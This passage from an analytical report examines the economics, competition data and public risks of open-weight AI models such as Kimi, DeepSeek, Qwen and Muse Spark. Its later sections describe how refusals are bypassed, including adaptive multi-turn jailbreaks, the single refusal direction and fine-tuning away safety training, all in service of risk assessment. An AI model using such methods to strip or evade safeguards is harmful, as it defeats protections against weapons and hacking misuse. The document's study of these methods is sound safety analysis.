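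A valuation of $50 billion is about 50 times Moonshot's annualized sales in August. Investors who pay that much are betting on future profits, which might come from closed products or from a market with fewer competitors, so their investment doesn't show that giving away weights is profitable.

Shareholders can also change their minds quickly. On the day Moonshot launched K3, Z.ai's shares fell 28% and MiniMax's fell 15%, according to 虎嗅网. By July 20 they were nearly 70% and 85% below their peaks. Investors could see how soon a rival might overtake Z.ai, even though it had not lost its models or customers that day. Open-weight developers are especially exposed to this risk because their customers can often switch to a better model without changing hosts.

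Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of €11.7 billion. The Dutch company ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines, contributed €1.3 billion of the money raised. DeepSeek long relied on High-Flyer, a hedge fund also founded by DeepSeek's founder, Liang. High-Flyer's funding let it release models for years without earning much from them. China Money Network reports that outside investors have since valued DeepSeek at around $74 billion.

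### State support and the charge of dumping

Governments are among these companies' investors. In March 2025, state-backed funds and companies from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan into Z.ai, two and a half times its revenue that year. China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, took part in Moonshot's May 2026 funding round. France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, owns part of Mistral.

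Not all of this is a subsidy. China Mobile invested alongside private companies such as Meituan, and if it paid the same price for its shares, it may simply have expected a good return. The state-owned bank ICBC was among the first to use Moonshot's product for financial companies, but that is a subsidy only if the bank paid more than the product was worth. Support from a city government that wants a famous AI company nearby is easier to call a subsidy, because the city gains even if the shares do badly.

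Critics accuse Chinese AI companies of dumping, which in trade law usually means selling a product abroad for less than at home. The charge is weak by that definition, because anyone in China can download the same weights for free. 钛媒体 also reports that Chinese companies can charge several times as much for the same hosted service abroad as they do at home, where a price war has left them little profit.

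The critics have a better case if by dumping they mean selling below cost. Z.ai's losses show that its revenue doesn't cover its spending, and competitors without patient investors may struggle to match its prices. But a company can make money on every token and still lose money overall because it is training its next model. American developers of closed models have also spent billions of investors' dollars while charging less than their total costs, so losses alone don't show whether a company is dumping or spending heavily to grow.

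The usual fear about below-cost prices is that the seller will raise them once its rivals have gone. Releasing the weights makes that harder. When DeepSeek raised its prices in August, it released the new weights under the MIT License on the same day, so any host could offer the model for less. Customers would be in a weaker position if Chinese developers drove others out of the market and then closed their next models.

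Antidumping duties would be a poor remedy because governments normally base them on the difference between the home price and the export price, which is zero for weights that are free everywhere.

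## Usage, price and performance data on competition

A developer that loses money on its open-weight models may still make the market more competitive. If open weights have increased competition, buyers should have more suppliers, pay less and find it easier to switch. Hosts of open-weight models compete hard on price, but closed developers still earn most of the revenue, and it is hard to tell how much more they would charge if nobody released weights. Each data source covers a different part of the market, and almost none covers the models that companies run on their own servers.

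### What downloads measure

Hugging Face's download counts measure how often people and programs fetch a model's files. In the summer of 2026, 1.5% of its nearly 3 million public model repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads, and about 86% had been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a summary of Hugging Face's summer report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

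Downloads are less concentrated than that share suggests, because 1.5% is still about 44,000 repositories, and most downloads are of models that don't compete with ChatGPT or Claude. Among models of known size, those with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of downloads, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. In *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman analyzes a July 2026 snapshot of 3,000 models. The most downloaded was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a tiny model that helps programs search text by meaning, with 255 million downloads, or 9.1% of the sample's total. A company's testing system may download a model like that every time it starts, while a host can download Kimi K3 once and serve it to a million people.

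Totals from different counts don't match either. Friedman's sample adds up to about 2.8 billion downloads, but *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports only 2.2 billion for 851,000 models over the five years to August 2025. Either automated downloads have grown enormously or the two datasets use different counting rules. Fortune (2026) also compared figures from different sources. It set Alibaba's claim of 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months beside 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, but Alibaba supplied its own number, while the other two came from Hugging Face.

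Derivative models are better evidence that people are building on a release. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen in the summer, 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models, according to Constellation Research. The count had passed 170,000 by the fall report, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Alibaba's figure is more than 300,000. All these counts can include copies that were only compressed or converted to another file format.

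Likes on the site are a poor guide to use. According to theCUBE Research's analysis of the summer report, only one repository was among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked in 2026.

### Chinese models' share of tokens

OpenRouter, the marketplace that passes requests to developers and hosts, counts the tokens people use. Open-weight models handled about a fifth of them in the summer of 2025. By mid-2026, their share had reached 69% of the tokens that could be classed as open or closed, according to Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*.

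Figures for the Chinese share vary widely because they measure different things. The study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens found that Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13% of weekly use over roughly a year to November 2025, and nearly 30% in their best weeks. More recent claims usually come from OpenRouter's rankings. 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* reported that the six most popular models there in July 2026 were all Chinese, with Claude Opus 4.7 seventh. In August, Mozilla found that eight of the top ten had open weights and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. A top-ten list omits hundreds of other models, so it doesn't show a share of all tokens. The 41% in the title of 龙's article is a share of Hugging Face downloads.

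OpenRouter makes it easy to switch between models, which attracts developers who care about price. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic instead, and ChatGPT conversations don't pass through the site. Free offers also inflate its token counts. In August, Z.ai gave away an unnamed model there for six days, which added a large number of tokens that no customer had chosen to pay for.

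### Who gets the money

Vercel's gateway, which also passes requests on to many models, reports spending as well as tokens. Its figures for July 2026 appear in Vercel's *Open weight models for teams routing production traffic off frontier APIs*. The last row of this table is what remains after subtracting the first two:

| | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 36% | 8.6% |
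| Anthropic | 29.8% | 65.1% |
| Other closed models | About 34% | About 26% |

Anthropic's average price, calculated as spending divided by tokens, is about nine times the open-weight average, and the other closed developers' is about three times. In coding agents, the gateway's largest use, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens, while Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending. Teams seem to use cheap models for routine work and expensive ones when mistakes matter.

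Open-weight models had handled only 11% of the gateway's tokens in April. Their share of spending also more than doubled, and GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 account for the whole increase. But Moonshot was the only company selling K3 until July 27, so some of that money was spent on K3 before its weights could be downloaded.

Ramp, which issues company cards and pays bills for American businesses, tracks which AI companies its customers pay. Its data can show closed developers gaining or losing customers. But a business that runs Qwen on rented Amazon servers appears as an Amazon customer, and one that runs it on its own machines doesn't appear.

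Surveys could fill this gap, but their results conflict. The claim that three providers have 88% of US enterprise use comes from a November 2025 survey of about 500 American decision-makers. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm and major investor in Anthropic, ran the survey and put Anthropic's share at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%. The figures cover paid API access, so they leave out private installations, and they predate the growth on OpenRouter and Vercel in 2026.

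Open models look far stronger in Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers, in which 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. The two surveys can both be right, because Mozilla counts a developer who experiments with Gemma the same as one whose employer spends $1 million a year on Qwen. Its respondents were also 12 percentage points less likely to get open models into production than closed ones.

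### How many months behind

The usual way to measure the performance gap is to take an open-weight model's score and find out when a closed model first reached it. The answer depends on the test:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.
- Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its own index and averages the gap since January 2026.
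- Mozilla uses data from METR, a research organization that estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete half the time.
- Hugging Face's fall report, according to 凤凰网, relies on a combined ranking called AI World.
- *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on nine public benchmarks and eight whose questions are private.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looks only at cybersecurity.

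| Source | Gap |
|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by December 3, 2026 |
| Hugging Face, fall 2026 | 2 to 5 months |
| Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| LessWrong, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Barry | 6 to 7 months |
| LessWrong, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Raschka's two figures differ only because time passed. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on November 4. The gap has grown by one day each day since then, and will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears. An estimate made on release day therefore favors open models compared with an average over several months, such as Epoch AI's.

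Mozilla measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by fitting METR's data. The length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag implies that the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can.

Open models lag behind closed ones by about twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones, which is the most worrying result for open models. Developers can train models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work.

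The performance gap between open-weight and closed models is much smaller than it was in 2023, but it hasn't shrunk steadily. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gave Meta's Llama 2 a combined score of 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5. On the LessWrong post's benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI previously estimated an average gap of three months. In Raschka's data, R1 was 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.

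American open-weight models are further behind. The best is Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model whose weights Amazon released on December 1, 2026. Raschka puts Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier and about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. All these estimates compare models the public can use, but closed developers may reach the same scores earlier with models they haven't released.

How much a gap of a few months matters can also depend on the job. Kimi K3 led a ranking of website coding when it came out, according to Mozilla. On a test of finding several facts in a million tokens of text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's larger V4 model scored 41%. On professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which is equivalent to winning about 63% of head-to-head comparisons.

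### What a completed task costs

Open-weight models are usually cheaper than closed ones, but the best open-weight models cost much more than the small ones. The prices here are list prices per million tokens from the summer of 2026, and those for Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash come from Vercel.

| Model | Weights | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10 | $50 |
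| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | $5 | $25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $4 (promotional) | $20 (promotional) |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3 | $15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | $0.08 | $0.18 |

Price per token can be misleading, because one model may need more tokens than another or fail more often. Suppose Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 each use 200,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens per attempt at a programming task. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test in Hugging Face's fall report, K3 solved 69% of tasks and Fable 5 solved somewhat more. The example assumes that Fable 5 solves 75% and that a failed task has the same chance of success on the next try.

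| | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $0.90 | $3.00 |
| Success rate | 69% | 75% |
| Model cost per completed task | $1.30 | $4.00 |
| Failed attempts per completed task | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Total if each failure wastes $40 of an engineer's time | $19.28 | $17.33 |

K3 is much cheaper if software can detect failures. If an engineer has to find them, Fable 5 becomes cheaper once each failure costs more than about $23. That threshold is very sensitive to the success rates, and would rise to about $144 if Fable 5 solved only 70% of tasks. K3 would also lose its advantage in model cost if it needed about three times as many tokens as Fable 5 for the same work.

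### The savings that buyers leave unclaimed

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, asked how much buyers could save by choosing better and cheaper open models. They collected daily usage and prices for every model on OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and added scores from four benchmarks. Three of these cover general knowledge, graduate-level science and programming, and the fourth is based on which of two anonymous answers people preferred.

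Open models averaged about 21% of tokens but only 4% of revenue. These seem to be the figures the Open Source Initiative cites in its case for openness, so they are more than a year old. Weighted by use, closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. On the science test, open models scored about 90% as well as closed ones. Open models took 27 weeks to match the best closed model on that test in early 2024 and 13 weeks in early 2025.

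Nagle and Yue compared models with similar prices and scores, and found that open models were used 63% to 88% less than closed ones. They stress that this is a correlation, since open and closed models also differ in reputation, reliability and other ways that the data don't capture. In some versions of the calculation, the result was not statistically significant.

To estimate the savings, Nagle and Yue searched 14 weeks of data for closed models that were "observably dominated", meaning that an open model both scored higher and cost less. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cost $2.00 per million input tokens and scored 67% on the science test. A Qwen model cost $0.18 and scored 75%, yet people used GPT-4.1 far more. They then calculated what customers would have paid if all use of dominated models had moved to the better open ones.

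Switching to suitable open models would have cut spending on OpenRouter by 57% to 80%, depending on the benchmark and on how a model was chosen when several were suitable. The median was 70.6%. Applying that median to an estimated $35.1 billion for the whole market in 2025 gives the paper's headline figure of $24.8 billion in unrealized savings.

This figure is best treated as an upper bound on what buyers were wasting, because it assigns no value to anything the benchmarks leave out and ignores the cost of switching. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market. Nagle and Yue argue that its users are unusually willing to try open models, so buyers elsewhere may miss even more savings. That is reasonable for usage, but big customers elsewhere may pay less because they negotiated discounts. The savings would also be a loss to closed developers, which would probably cut prices before losing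 so many customers.

A less famous estimate in the paper better measures what open models already contribute. If open models had not existed and their users had moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, spending across the market would have risen by only 1.0% to 3.5%, or $350 million to $1.23 billion. The increase is small because few people used open models and because closed developers also sell cheap small models. Buyers could therefore get some of the $24.8 billion by switching to a cheaper closed model. But the estimate assumes that closed models would have had the same prices without open models. If open models have pushed down the prices of small closed models, the true benefit is larger.

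### Why buyers stay with closed models

Switching costs are the most obvious reason. Changing a model's name in a program takes a minute, but Vercel warns that a prompt written for one model can work worse on another, even if the new model has higher scores. Models also format requests to outside tools differently, and a mismatch can make those requests fail without an error message. A company that leaves a closed model may also have to supply its own content moderation. In Xu and colleagues' economic model, these would count as experience that a deployer can't transfer to a new model.

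Switching is not rare, though. Three-quarters of the larger teams on Vercel's gateway changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between June and July 2026. These teams had already paid for a system that makes switching easy, so their behavior doesn't show how often a bank with one long contract would switch.

Many buyers also want a supplier they can hold responsible if something goes wrong. An established developer offers security certifications, support and legal recourse, which a small host may not. In Mozilla's survey, developers' most common complaint about open models was the cost of infrastructure, at 27%, followed by security, privacy or compliance at 26%. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. This suggests that cheaper hosting and better support could win more customers than slightly higher benchmark scores.

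Some companies also avoid open models because of misconceptions. A company that runs an open model on its own servers need not send its data anywhere, but Nagle told Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, that some companies believe an open model will make their private data public. Some also wrongly assume that a Chinese model sends their prompts to China even when an American company hosts it.

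Buyers may also be noticing quality that benchmarks don't measure. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Lambert argues that many of the most impressive recent improvements in closed models don't show up on public benchmarks. The claim is hard to check, but open models' longer lag on private benchmarks supports it. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert expects open models to do best in repetitive automation, and Vercel's split between tokens and spending fits that forecast.

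### Whether releases lower prices or create new companies

Open weights create competition among hosts. In September 2025, 16 companies sold access to DeepSeek V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. Five providers offered Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set the price. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was weak (–0.23) and may only reflect hosts' preference for models that are cheap to run.

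The effect of open releases on closed developers' prices is harder to establish. Mozilla found that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. Better chips, more efficient models and competition among closed developers would all have lowered prices without any open releases. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that closed developers cut prices after major open releases, but they also cut prices when they replace old models or when another closed developer undercuts them. OpenAI changed the price of its GPT-5.6 family twice within a month in 2026, and competition from Moonshot, competition from Anthropic or neither could plausibly explain the changes. Open models have not stopped Anthropic from introducing a more expensive tier, Fable 5, which costs twice as much as Opus 5.

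A researcher could isolate the effect of an open release on prices by studying one that surprised the market. The study would compare price changes for closed models that suddenly faced a similar free competitor with those for closed models that did a different job, such as generating video. If prices fell only in the first group, the release would be the likely cause. Nagle and Yue's regressions don't make this comparison, and Jamison and Yu estimate what leads developers to choose openness, not how it affects prices.

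Evidence on new companies has the same weakness, because a list of models or hosts can't show how many businesses would have started anyway by renting a closed model. Still, hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI depend on open weights for much of what they sell, so some would probably not exist in their present form without them. Other developers also build on released models. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the American open models with over 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were versions of Chinese models. But many were only compressed or adapted to particular chips, and Nvidia and AMD published more new repositories than any other company.

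### Does power move to chips and clouds?

The common objection that free models only shift market power to the companies that own the hardware has some merit. Nvidia makes most of the chips that run large models and earns a high profit margin on them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together receive more than 60% of the world's spending on rented cloud infrastructure, according to Synergy Research Group. Sixteen hosts may compete to sell access to DeepSeek V3 while most of them buy chips from the same supplier.

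Lee and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in llama.cpp, a free program for running models on personal machines. About 800 of its accepted contributions are for Nvidia's CUDA, nearly twice as many as for Apple's chips. In February 2026 the program's founding team joined Hugging Face, so the company that distributes most open models now also employs the people who maintain a leading program for running them. Lee and colleagues argue that openness has moved control to new places without getting rid of it.

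But closed models depend on the same kinds of chips and data centers, so the objection explains why open weights don't solve the problem but gives no reason to think they make it worse. Open weights may even help a little, because a chipmaker needs models to run on its chips, and a company such as Cerebras can download an open model without asking OpenAI for permission. Llama.cpp has also received hundreds of contributions for Huawei's and Intel's chips combined. The prospects for Nvidia's rivals are uncertain, though. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, one of its best-known challengers, and hired Groq's founder.

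Cloud companies benefit more clearly. Amazon now earns money from hosting Claude and other companies' open models and from renting out the servers that run both, and it has an open model of its own. Lambert predicts in Interconnects that a few closed labs will form an oligopoly like today's cloud market, while revenue from open models will be spread over many companies. If most of those companies rent from the same three cloud providers, that revenue will be less widely spread than it appears.

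### Do open models depend on closed ones?

Another objection is that some open-weight developers compete by distilling closed models, which means training on their answers. This can be much cheaper than learning to produce such answers from scratch. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web.

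DeepSeek has denied part of this. When *Nature* published its paper on R1 in 2025, the company told reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples produced by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used in training might include text written by other AI systems. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. It is standard at least when a company distills its own models, as Google does for Gemma, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's models when the competitor forbids it.

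Outsiders can't easily check the accusations, because the accused companies haven't published their training data and only the closed developers have the account records. Assuming 5,000 tokens per exchange, Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would total 80 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V4. That is too few to replace the main phase of training. But copied answers could still matter a lot later, when a developer teaches the model to reason, write code and use tools, because a small number of good examples can change its behavior considerably.

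A US official told Reuters that the government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If the official is right, today's customers benefit from real competition, but that competition depends on companies it harms. Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that, if the claims hold, open models largely rely on work that closed developers paid for. Closed developers would then have less reason to pay for the next advance, and open models could follow the frontier but would struggle to lead it. Kimi K3 ranks first in website coding, however, so an open model can lead in at least one area, regardless of what its developer learned from others.

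Copying may also be getting harder. Lambert points out that a model's answers used to be the most useful thing to copy, but much of the value now lies in the simulated tasks developers use to train their coding agents, which customers never see. If open developers relied mainly on copied answers, they should start to fall further behind. On Raschka's index, Moonshot was closer to the frontier in November 2026 than in July, but two releases are too few to rule out a wider gap later.

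## Public benefits and harms: user cases, surveys and risk assessments

Open-weight models give the public cheap tokens, but so do closed developers' small models. Other benefits of open weights depend on people having the weights themselves. The main danger does too, because nobody can take the weights back after release. The worst fears concern the largest models, although most of the documented benefits come from small ones.

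### Benefits that depend on having the weights

Advocates say open-weight models benefit research. NTIA noted in 2024 that Meta expected to have 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of that year, while leading universities had hundreds. Academics can't train models on that scale, but they can study the internals of a model someone else has trained if they have its weights. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that a single pattern of internal activity largely determined whether each model refused a harmful request. The result helps explain why safety training is fragile, but it also gave people an easy way to switch refusals off.

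Open tools can also help languages too small to interest commercial developers. Hao (2022), in *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people*, reports that Te Hiku Media, the broadcaster behind the te reo Māori speech models, collected 310 hours of labeled speech from about 2,500 people in ten days. Mozilla explains that the broadcaster's license keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Te Hiku Media benefited from other people's open tools but restricted its own data, so the case supports local ownership more than openness in general.

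In *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model*, Mrisho and colleagues (2020) tested PlantVillage Nuru, a phone app that diagnoses cassava diseases offline, so it can be used where there is no signal. From a single leaf, Nuru was right 65% of the time, compared with 40% to 58% for agricultural advisers and 18% to 31% for farmers. Checking six leaves per plant raised its accuracy to between 74% and 88%. A closed model that ran on the phone would have been just as useful to the farmers, but someone would have had to build one for them.

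Companies can keep confidential data on their own machines by running open-weight models there. Thomson Reuters uses a version of Alibaba's Qwen that it has "substantially retrained" and runs entirely on its own infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb also uses Qwen, for customer service, but says it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers. This keeps the data away from Alibaba but not from the provider, so for privacy it is much like renting a closed model.

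The last benefit is continued access when a vendor withdraws a model. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a programming model that roughly 100 research papers had used. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) objected that other researchers would no longer be able to check those results. OpenAI then agreed to keep Codex available to researchers. Researchers with downloaded weights would not have needed its agreement, though they would still have needed computers to run the model. A company that rents an open model from a host can also lose access if the host drops it.

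None of these cases clearly required a model near the frontier. Even the largest model in the refusal study was less than 3% of the size of Kimi K3. But some research does need a strong model, because researchers can't learn from small models how the most capable systems misbehave. DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent safety researchers examine a model that was close to the best closed models of its time.

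### What surveys of users can tell

Individual cases don't show how many people benefit. In 2026, Mozilla and the research company SlashData published a developer survey of about 1,400 people, including 954 professional developers. Of these respondents, 29% used only open models, 21% used only closed ones, and half used both. These groups add up to 100%, so the survey describes people who already use AI models, not all developers. Respondents used open models for an average of 5.1 kinds of work and closed models for 4.6.

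Mozilla blames poor tooling, more than a lack of money, for the difficulty of getting open models into production. Infrastructure cost was the most common complaint, but people who had given up on open models mentioned it about as often as people who were still using them. Those who had given up mentioned operational problems more often than current users did. Larger companies also did better than small ones at getting closed models into production, but not open ones. Bigger budgets alone evidently don't solve the problem, although large companies may also have stricter legal reviews for models without a vendor behind them.

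The results varied widely by region. Closed models were ahead in South America and Western Europe. In South Asia, 39% of respondents named security, privacy or compliance as an obstacle, compared with 18% in Greater China. The sample from Oceania was only 39 people, too few to draw conclusions about the Māori broadcaster's region. The survey covered developers, so it did not include users such as cassava farmers.

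Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, also helped with an earlier survey. McKinsey worked with the Mozilla Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation on *Open source technology in the age of AI* (2025), which surveyed more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries. More than half said their organizations used open source AI, and 60% reported lower implementation costs than with similar proprietary tools, but 48% said proprietary tools delivered value faster. That last finding is more credible because it isn't what a sponsor would want to hear.

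*The Economic and Workforce Impacts of Open Source AI*, a Meta-sponsored Linux Foundation report from the same year, says that 89% of organizations using AI use some form of open source AI. That can include programming tools such as PyTorch, which nearly everyone in the field uses, including closed developers, so the figure is weak evidence about who runs open-weight models.

A sponsor can influence a survey's results without falsifying anything, by choosing whom to ask and what counts as use. Menlo Ventures, for example, counted only paid access. People who care about open models are also more likely to answer questions about them. None of these surveys included a question about what respondents would have done without open weights, so none can measure how much respondents gained.

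Journalists' interviews have a similar problem. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports a claim by the chief executive of DevRev, a maker of customer support software, that open models were almost as accurate as frontier models on business tasks. DevRev created the benchmark behind that claim. The claim may well be right about routine customer questions, but DevRev has an interest in telling customers that the cheaper models it uses are good enough.

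### What a developer can't undo

To prevent misuse, the developer of a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious patterns across conversations, and ban accounts. If the developer discovers a serious problem, it can change the model for everyone that day.

Most of a developer's safeguards against misuse stop working once it releases a model's weights. Filters and monitoring are separate programs, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is part of the weights, but further training can weaken or remove it. The developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the old one will keep it.

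Attackers can get past the safeguards of closed models too. In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, an automated attacker that adapted over several turns got past Muse Spark's refusals on 44.6% of a general set of forbidden requests, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer of a closed model can still notice such an attacker and cut off the account, but nobody monitors an open-weight copy on a private server.

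Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's original training makes it harder to add later. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the missing material, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so filtering works best against people who don't already have that information.

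### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing an open model is the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools, such as search engines and closed models. Someone who misuses an open model might have managed just as well with those tools, so the possibility of misuse alone doesn't show that the release is harmful. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to assess marginal risk. An assessor names a specific threat, estimates how serious it already is and how well existing defenses work, and looks for evidence that open models make it worse. The assessor also considers how hard the added risk would be to defend against and states the remaining uncertainty. Most of the earlier studies that the paper evaluated had skipped several of these steps.

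NTIA adopted the idea in its 2024 report, which weighed marginal benefits as well as marginal risks. It recommended against restricting open weights at that time because it found too little evidence to justify restrictions, and it asked the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act. It was also cautious about the benefits, warning that open weights could make a market look more competitive than it is, and that developers of open models usually don't see how people use them, which makes the models harder to improve.

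A model's marginal risk depends on which models it is compared with. Suppose the best open model can do 60 of 100 dangerous tasks and a new one can do 65 (invented numbers). The new model's marginal risk is small. But after five releases that each add 5 tasks, anyone can download a model that does 85, even though every release passed the marginal-risk test. A fixed limit on dangerous capabilities avoids this problem, but a developer may have to withhold a model even when an equally dangerous one is already available.

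OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. It was slightly more capable in biology than existing open models, but not a substantial advance over them. This is a better test than counting refusals, because a malicious user would also retrain the model, but it assumes that the developer's attempt is about as good as an attacker's.

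The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in a September 2025 evaluation that a common jailbreaking technique got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. This gap matters a lot to a company offering DeepSeek to customers, but less for a determined attacker, who can remove an open model's refusals however good they are. The agency's task included comparing American and Chinese AI, so it was not disinterested.

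In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter safeguards to its closed model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with some scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent two months later. Since open models trail closed ones by months, a comparable open model was likely within about a year.

Meta's April 2026 report suggests that one had. It compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tests of the difficult steps that an attacker would face:

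| Test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out a plan | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Meta's Muse Spark scored higher than model A on chemistry, the same on carrying out a plan and slightly lower on biology. By these scores, publishing Muse Spark would have added little to the biological risk model A already posed. But Meta concluded that Muse Spark was probably "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards. If that is right, model A, which people could already download, may have been high risk too.

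### Why Meta held back Muse Spark and then released a later version

Meta lowered its risk rating for Muse Spark to "moderate or lower" after adding safeguards. The model refused 98% of requests on one biology test, and Meta set up systems to detect persistent misuse and track suspicious users over time. Those systems run on Meta's servers, so the lower rating applied to the model inside Meta's assistant and would not automatically apply to a downloaded copy.

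Meta kept the weights closed when it launched Muse Spark in April 2026 because internal testing found risks it couldn't safely contain in an open release. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, later told Bloomberg that some risks had reached high levels early in training, "particularly around bio risk", according to Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) found that version 1.1 also reached the high-risk threshold before safeguards were applied. Meta also had commercial reasons to keep its best model closed, but the ratings are consistent with Wang's explanation.

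The model Meta published on October 15 was version 1.2. Meta said it had given Muse Spark Open additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks, and that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's framework. The company promised a full evaluation report soon.

That report would need to explain what changed. More safety training makes a model refuse more reliably, which helps against casual misuse, but it doesn't necessarily remove the model's knowledge. The important question is how dangerous Muse Spark Open becomes after someone tries to remove that training, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This wouldn't require special software. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for further training on the day of the release. An attacker could weaken the safety training with the same tools a hospital could use to adapt the model.

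By October, people could already download Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which Lambert ranks above Muse Spark Open. Muse Spark Open therefore probably added less risk over other open models than it would have in April, even if the model itself was no safer.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced in October 2026 that it had reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, AsiaOne reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot had removed cybersecurity material from the training text and from the simulated tasks on which the model practiced, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's summary of a Reuters article. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would extend hacking ability beyond what already existed.

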